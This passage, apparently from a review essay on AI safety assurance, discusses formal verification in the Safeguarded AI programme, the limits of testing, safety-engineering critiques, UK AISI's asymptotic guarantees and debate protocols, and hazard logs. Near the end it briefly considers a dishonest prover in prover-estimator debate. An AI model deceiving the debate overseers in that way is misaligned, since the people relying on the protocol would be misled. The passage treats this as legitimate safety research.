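Some researchers nevertheless want AI developers to rely on quantitative guarantees whose assumptions others can audit. Researchers in reward learning theory, for instance, study whether a small error in the assumed link between a person's preferences and behaviour leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. If so, an imperfect model of people may be good enough, but if a slight error can have a large effect, developers should not rely on that method.

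*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a more ambitious version for a programme at ARIA, a British research agency. AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of the environment and a definition of safety. Another AI would search for a proof that the controller's probability of causing harm in that model is below a stated limit, and a formally verified program would check the proof. The proof concerns the finished controller, so it doesn't require a theorem that training converges. Its assumptions are in the model of the environment, which teams of people would have to audit.

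Dalrymple's main argument is the familiar one that tests give little assurance about inputs they didn't include. If a system passes 1,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only on inputs like those tested. Testing therefore also relies on an assumption about the world, namely that future inputs will resemble the tested ones.

One objection is that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The plan would address this with tools that let experts model particular systems, such as electricity grids or clinical trials, and refine the models over time. This narrows the task, but an expert may still leave out the cause of the next accident. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make a related point about mathematics, where the user wants a valid proof and a proof checker can verify exactly that, whereas few other goals are as easy to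 state.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise another objection, this one from safety engineering. They expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted how practical these methods are even for much simpler software. Dalrymple proposes to let advanced AI search for the proofs and to train controllers that are easier to verify. The two positions are partly compatible, because Dalrymple's programme aims first at specific applications, while Feakins and colleagues are concerned with general-purpose systems. Successfully controlling a power grid would be weak evidence that the method works for an AI assistant with internet access.

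Critics also expect verified systems to cost too much, or companies to prefer ordinary AI. Dalrymple planned to answer the cost objection with a simulated controller that outperforms unverified ones, and the objection about companies' preferences with a working deployment in industry. Whether either answer succeeds depends on the programme's results.

### Guarantees as part of a safety case

UK AISI's alignment team thinks tests of current models may be too weak and full formal verification may be too hard, so it looks for asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a system will meet a specification if it is trained for long enough, on good enough data, with a large enough network. Such a proof doesn't establish what counts as enough for a particular system. The team would combine it with evidence that training has converged, tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings.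 It says it is far from having a complete case of this kind.

A commenter on the team's agenda argued that some concepts, such as "systematic human error", are too broad to formalise first and apply later, since almost any human error looks systematic in a detailed enough model. The team replied that it would make a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions, and design a debate protocol that reports uncertainty whenever a different choice of that fraction could reverse the answer. The team acknowledged that this is still a large assumption about people, but it no longer requires their errors to be unbiased.

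Feakins and colleagues think that such safety cases focus too much on the decision to deploy. They compare AI with aircraft, which are safe because engineers reduced risks throughout design and manufacture, not just because test flights ended without a crash. A safety case that only confirms a decision already made becomes what engineers call "paper safety". They recommend that developers identify hazards early, record what they did about each one, name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk, and continue this work until the system goes out of service.

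Developers can accept this criticism and still use theorems. They could list each assumption in a hazard log, with the measurement that supports it, the person responsible and the result that would require withdrawing the system. The log could also state what happens if the assumption fails, since some failures are easier to accept than others. In prover-estimator debate, for example, unstable arguments may cause an honest prover to lose but don't help a dishonest one. Developers can sometimes replace an assumption with one that is easier for them to check, as LoSBO does by using a limit on the function's slope instead of on its RKHS norm.
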